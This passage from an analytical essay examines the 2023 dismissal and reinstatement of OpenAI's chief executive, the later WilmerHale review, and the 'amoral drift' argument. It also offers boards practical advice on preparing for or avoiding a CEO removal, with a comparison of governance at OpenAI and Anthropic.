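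The directors also spoke to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would run OpenAI. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, recalled that the other directors were much more supportive and that Toner was probably the keenest. Toner denied arranging the call and disputed that the others supported a merger, according to Marketing AI Institute. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

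On Sunday 19 November, Altman came to OpenAI's office to negotiate, but the talks failed. Murati was trying to bring him back, so the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Late that night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. Microsoft proposed a new subsidiary that would also hire other OpenAI staff.

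On Monday 20 November, employees threatened in a public letter to follow Altman to Microsoft unless he returned and the directors resigned. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Sutskever also signed, and later called his change of side a "Hail Mary" to stop the company being destroyed, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026).

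The staff also had money at stake. Before the dismissal, OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital at a valuation of about $86 billion, up from about $29 billion in a sale earlier in 2023. Shares worth $1 million at the earlier price could therefore bring an employee roughly $3 million, but only if the new sale went ahead.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, the two sides agreed in principle that Altman would return under a new board. Bret Taylor would chair it, with the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo as the other initial members. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. The old directors won some concessions, since Altman accepted an investigation of the events and did not get his board seat back at first.

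### The WilmerHale review

The new board appointed Taylor and Summers to oversee the investigation, and they hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the report itself.

According to that summary, the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors moved quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. They expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

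Both sides can cite these findings. The review found that Altman's conduct didn't compel the board to dismiss him, but a board may lawfully dismiss a chief executive without being compelled to. The review didn't find that the directors had broken the law or invented their concerns, nor did it find that they had made a good decision. The new board had agreed to take Altman back before the investigation began, so it had reason to want findings that supported his return. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to question Taylor's or Summers's independence. Outsiders can't check the findings without the report.

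### Why the decision did not last

One explanation is that the directors prepared badly and explained too little. Murati, who had given Sutskever much of his evidence, still pressed the board for a fuller justification, Khaleej Times reported. She testified that the directors' handling of the dismissal "caused complete and utter chaos", according to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*. Nadella called the episode "amateur city" and said nobody had ever given him a clear explanation. Even Shear wrote when he took the job that the board had handled the removal very badly. Sutskever blamed the rush on the directors' inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

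Toner thinks secrecy was necessary. The directors acted abruptly to forestall Altman's opposition, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI board member gives her reasons for Sam Altman's short-lived dismissal*. A detailed statement would also have been hard to write without revealing that Murati, who was now running the company, was the main source. These are good reasons for silence before the vote, but weaker ones for silence over the following four days, when hundreds of employees were deciding whether to sign a letter and had heard a detailed account only from Altman's side.

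The second explanation is that OpenAI depended on people who wanted Altman back. Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives* reports that Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion since 2019 and supplied the computing power OpenAI needed to build its models. Microsoft also had rights to use OpenAI's technology, so employees who moved there could have continued much the same work. Rivals such as Google DeepMind were recruiting too. Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman* reports that Murati tried to hold the staff together partly by rallying them around OpenAI's largest partners.

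Murati and Sutskever are the best evidence for this explanation. Both knew the case against Altman at first hand or had written it down, so a vague public statement can't fully explain why they wanted him back. Both said they feared the company would collapse. Murati repeated in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted. Toner was more critical, saying that Murati had been waiting to see which side would win without realising that her own support would decide it.

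The third explanation is that the directors were wrong. Altman called the events an "incredible betrayal" in Gold and Delouya's *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (2026). Taylor said in 2024 that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. He and Summers wrote in The Economist that they had found Altman highly forthcoming during six months of nearly daily contact. Murati's position also gives this view some support, since she considered Altman deceptive at times but still wanted him to stay.

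But most of the employees who signed had not seen the evidence, and many of them stood to lose money. The complaints also continued after Altman returned. Murati testified that he kept telling different people different things. Toner said on the podcast Decoder in November 2026 that of course she would make the same decision again, and that the directors had known it would be painful. She added that if people's hopes for the future depend on one trustworthy person, they are in a bad position (Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026)).

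The first two explanations fit together. OpenAI's dependence on its staff and Microsoft made a reversal possible, and poor preparation made it fast. The reversal is poor evidence of whether the directors were right about Altman, because staff and investors with this much power could have undone a good decision as easily as a bad one.

### What others can do in reply

A board can legally dismiss a chief executive, but it can't make anyone work for the successor, invest in the company or supply it with computing power. Toner was trying to address this problem in her answer to the executives, since a board that would rather lose the company than betray its mission is harder to threaten. But her argument had a serious weakness that weekend, because if OpenAI had collapsed, most of its researchers might have continued the same work at Microsoft, outside any nonprofit's control.

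The letter grew quickly partly because each signature made the next one safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 150 of 770 employees will sign however many others do, another 250 will sign once 150 have, and another 300 will sign once 400 have. All 700 sign. But if a good explanation and a trusted successor persuade just 50 of the first group to wait, only 100 sign and the second group never joins. In this way, a modest improvement in the board's first message could have had a large effect, which also means that a board has little margin for error.

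*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a note in the Harvard Law Review, applies an argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales to OpenAI and Anthropic. Hart and Zingales used "amoral drift" to describe how a company can slide towards pure profit-seeking even if many of its shareholders care about other things. In their account, a bidder who cares only about profit offers slightly more than the shares are worth under responsible management. Each shareholder knows that one sale won't decide the outcome, so each sells, and the company ends up with an owner none of them wanted. According to the note, the two AI companies' structures probably can't withstand similar pressure from the people who supply their money and talent.

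The events of 2023 fit the mechanism quite well if employees take the place of shareholders. Nobody could buy the nonprofit, because it had no shares, but Microsoft could offer to hire its staff. An employee who cared about the mission could reasonably think staying alone wouldn't save it.

The argument explains people's motives less well. Sutskever said he was not worried about losing his equity, and both he and Murati said they wanted to save OpenAI. Nor had the directors dismissed Altman for choosing profit over the mission. Later events also support the argument only partly. The 2025 recapitalisation removed the old limits on investors' profits, which fits the argument, but the attorneys general also secured a legal duty to put the mission first on safety. So the pressure to drift is real, but officials who can enforce a charity's purpose can push against it.

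### Preparing for a dismissal

A board that may need to dismiss a chief executive should prepare while relations are still good, by making a succession plan and arranging standing legal advice. Both are normal for any board, so neither suggests that the board is planning a dismissal.

A written evidence file should separate what witnesses saw from what they heard, and include the original documents. According to the New Yorker reporter Ronan Farrow, Altman told the board in 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features. If accurate, this is much stronger evidence than most of Sutskever's memo, because a director heard the claim and a document contradicted it. Five such incidents would be more persuasive than 52 pages of screenshots from one colleague.

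The chief executive should have a chance to answer before the vote. Directors can do this without revealing their plans by sending written questions about each incident as it happens, as part of ordinary oversight, and keeping the answers on file.

**Independent counsel.** The company's general counsel works with the chief executive every day and may be a witness, so the board needs its own law firm. That firm can preserve messages, check the bylaws and interview witnesses. Witnesses are more likely to speak to a lawyer who can explain how the board will protect them.

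**The successor should agree in advance.** Murati had one night's notice. A successor should have read the file, accepted the reasons for the removal and decided to stay even if much of the staff objects. The board can ask candidates what they would do if half the researchers signed a letter of protest within days. If a candidate would try to bring the chief executive back, the board needs someone else. An outsider such as Shear can't calm staff who have never met him.

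Lawyers will want the board's statement of reasons to be short, to avoid a defamation claim, but it should contain at least one checkable fact. If true, a sentence such as "The chief executive twice told the board that a safety review had taken place, and the company's records show that it had not" would give employees a specific claim to assess. The board can give staff a longer explanation the same day, with the witnesses' names removed.

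**Early contact with people who can undo the decision.** The board should tell only its lawyers and the successor before the vote, because each additional person told raises the risk of a leak. If each person has a 5% chance of leaking, the risk is about 19% with four people and 40% with ten. Within an hour of the vote, directors should call the heads of research, safety and security, the main suppliers of computing power, the largest investors, and the attorneys general. One director can make each call, with every caller using the same facts.

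Security needs special attention because hundreds of people who expect to join a rival next week still have access to the model weights and the company's code. The head of security should be ready to limit bulk copying, and someone the board trusts should decide whether large training runs continue.

Before the removal, the directors should also agree what they will do if the reaction is worse than they expected, because they will bargain badly if they first settle this during the crisis. They might, for example, accept an outside inquiry or a different interim leader but refuse to let management choose the new directors.

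### Milder steps first

Dismissing a chief executive is hard to reverse without destroying the board's authority, so it is best reserved for serious misconduct backed by strong evidence. WilmerHale found that the directors had not made a full inquiry, which suggests that they skipped some useful steps.

OpenAI's board could have put Altman on paid leave for 30 days while lawyers investigated. The evidence from Sutskever arguably justified an inquiry more clearly than a dismissal, and Altman could have returned afterwards without the board reversing a decision. But a chief executive on leave can still organise staff and investors, as Altman did after his dismissal. Leave works better if the board immediately announces who will investigate and when the leave will end.

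A formal warning is less disruptive than removal. It should describe the conduct, the change the board expects, and what will happen if nothing changes within, say, 90 days. The main danger is that it gives the chief executive time to work against the directors who issued it, perhaps by misleading them about one another, as McCauley said Altman had done. Directors can reduce this danger by agreeing beforehand not to leave or propose changes to the board's membership until the 90 days are over.

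The board can also narrow the chief executive's authority. If the chief executive's reports about safety are unreliable, directors can take away the power to approve releases, supervise the head of safety themselves and require documents to support every claim that a review took place. These limits protect the public even if the chief executive's character never changes. They are less useful if the chief executive is dishonest about everything, because the board can't supervise every decision.

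Withholding pay gives boards little leverage over chief executives at these companies. In 2023 Altman took a small salary and said he owned no equity in OpenAI, so the directors had almost nothing to withhold. Anthropic's founders already hold large stakes. Altman may care more about limits on his outside interests, since he has invested in companies that do business with OpenAI. The board could refuse to approve new deals with those companies until he corrected the problem.

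At OpenAI, the Foundation can also replace Group directors who keep siding with management. This attracts less attention than dismissing a famous chief executive and doesn't disrupt anyone's daily work. Filling empty seats is easier still. The 2023 directors might have looked less isolated with another two or three experienced colleagues, although the new members could have voted against the dismissal.

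These steps suit problems that develop over months. If a chief executive is hiding a danger that is still growing, the board should first stop the dangerous work through the safety committee, then decide whether to remove the chief executive.

### OpenAI and Anthropic today

A dismissal at OpenAI would now be harder to start, because it would probably need votes from six of the Group's eight non-employee directors, whereas four were enough in 2023. Taylor, who chairs both boards, has publicly supported Altman since 2024.

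If the directors did agree, they would have some advantages over their predecessors. Six votes out of eight would be difficult to dismiss as a small faction. OpenAI buys computing power from several companies, so Microsoft alone could not as easily offer OpenAI's staff the same work on the same machines. Thousands of employees are also harder to move together than 770. The directors could explain their decision to two attorneys general who have a legal interest in the mission. If the dismissal concerned false reports about safety, the directors could argue that clause 8 of the California memorandum required them to ignore the effect on the share price. They should get a lawyer's written opinion on that first, since the memorandum doesn't say whether a personnel decision counts as a safety issue.

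The money involved makes it harder for a board to remove the chief executive. By the spring of 2026, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, about ten times its valuation in the 2023 share sale. Co-founder Greg Brockman testified that his own stake was worth about $30 billion. Employees and investors who expect a stock market listing have much more to lose from a crisis than they did in 2023.

At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to persuade directors to dismiss Dario Amodei. Dismissal would take four of the board's seven votes, and he and his sister hold two. The trustees could replace any of their appointees who refused, but that would be slow and would reveal the trustees' intentions.

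Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has one clear advantage over OpenAI's old board, which is that its trustees don't sit on the company's board. In 2023, the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman had to negotiate over their own seats, and three of them left the board as part of the settlement. If Anthropic's directors resigned under pressure, the trustees could still choose successors for the seats they control.

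OpenAI's employees could only threaten to leave. Mowshowitz believes that Anthropic's founders and employees together have enough votes to overrule the Trust. If so, they could respond to a chief executive's dismissal by abolishing the Trust that made it possible.

Because Anthropic is a listed company, it must also announce a chief executive's departure within four business days. Directors who call large investors beforehand need them to agree to keep the news confidential and not trade on it. Amazon and Google are investors and also supply much of Anthropic's computing power, so they could respond by putting pressure on the board in both roles.

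Toner said in her November interview that OpenAI and Anthropic are using AI in more and more stages of their research. If this continues, researchers' threats to resign will matter less, and control of the weights and data centres will matter more. Directors at either company should find out who could lock those systems, and whether that person would follow the board's instructions if the chief executive contradicted them.
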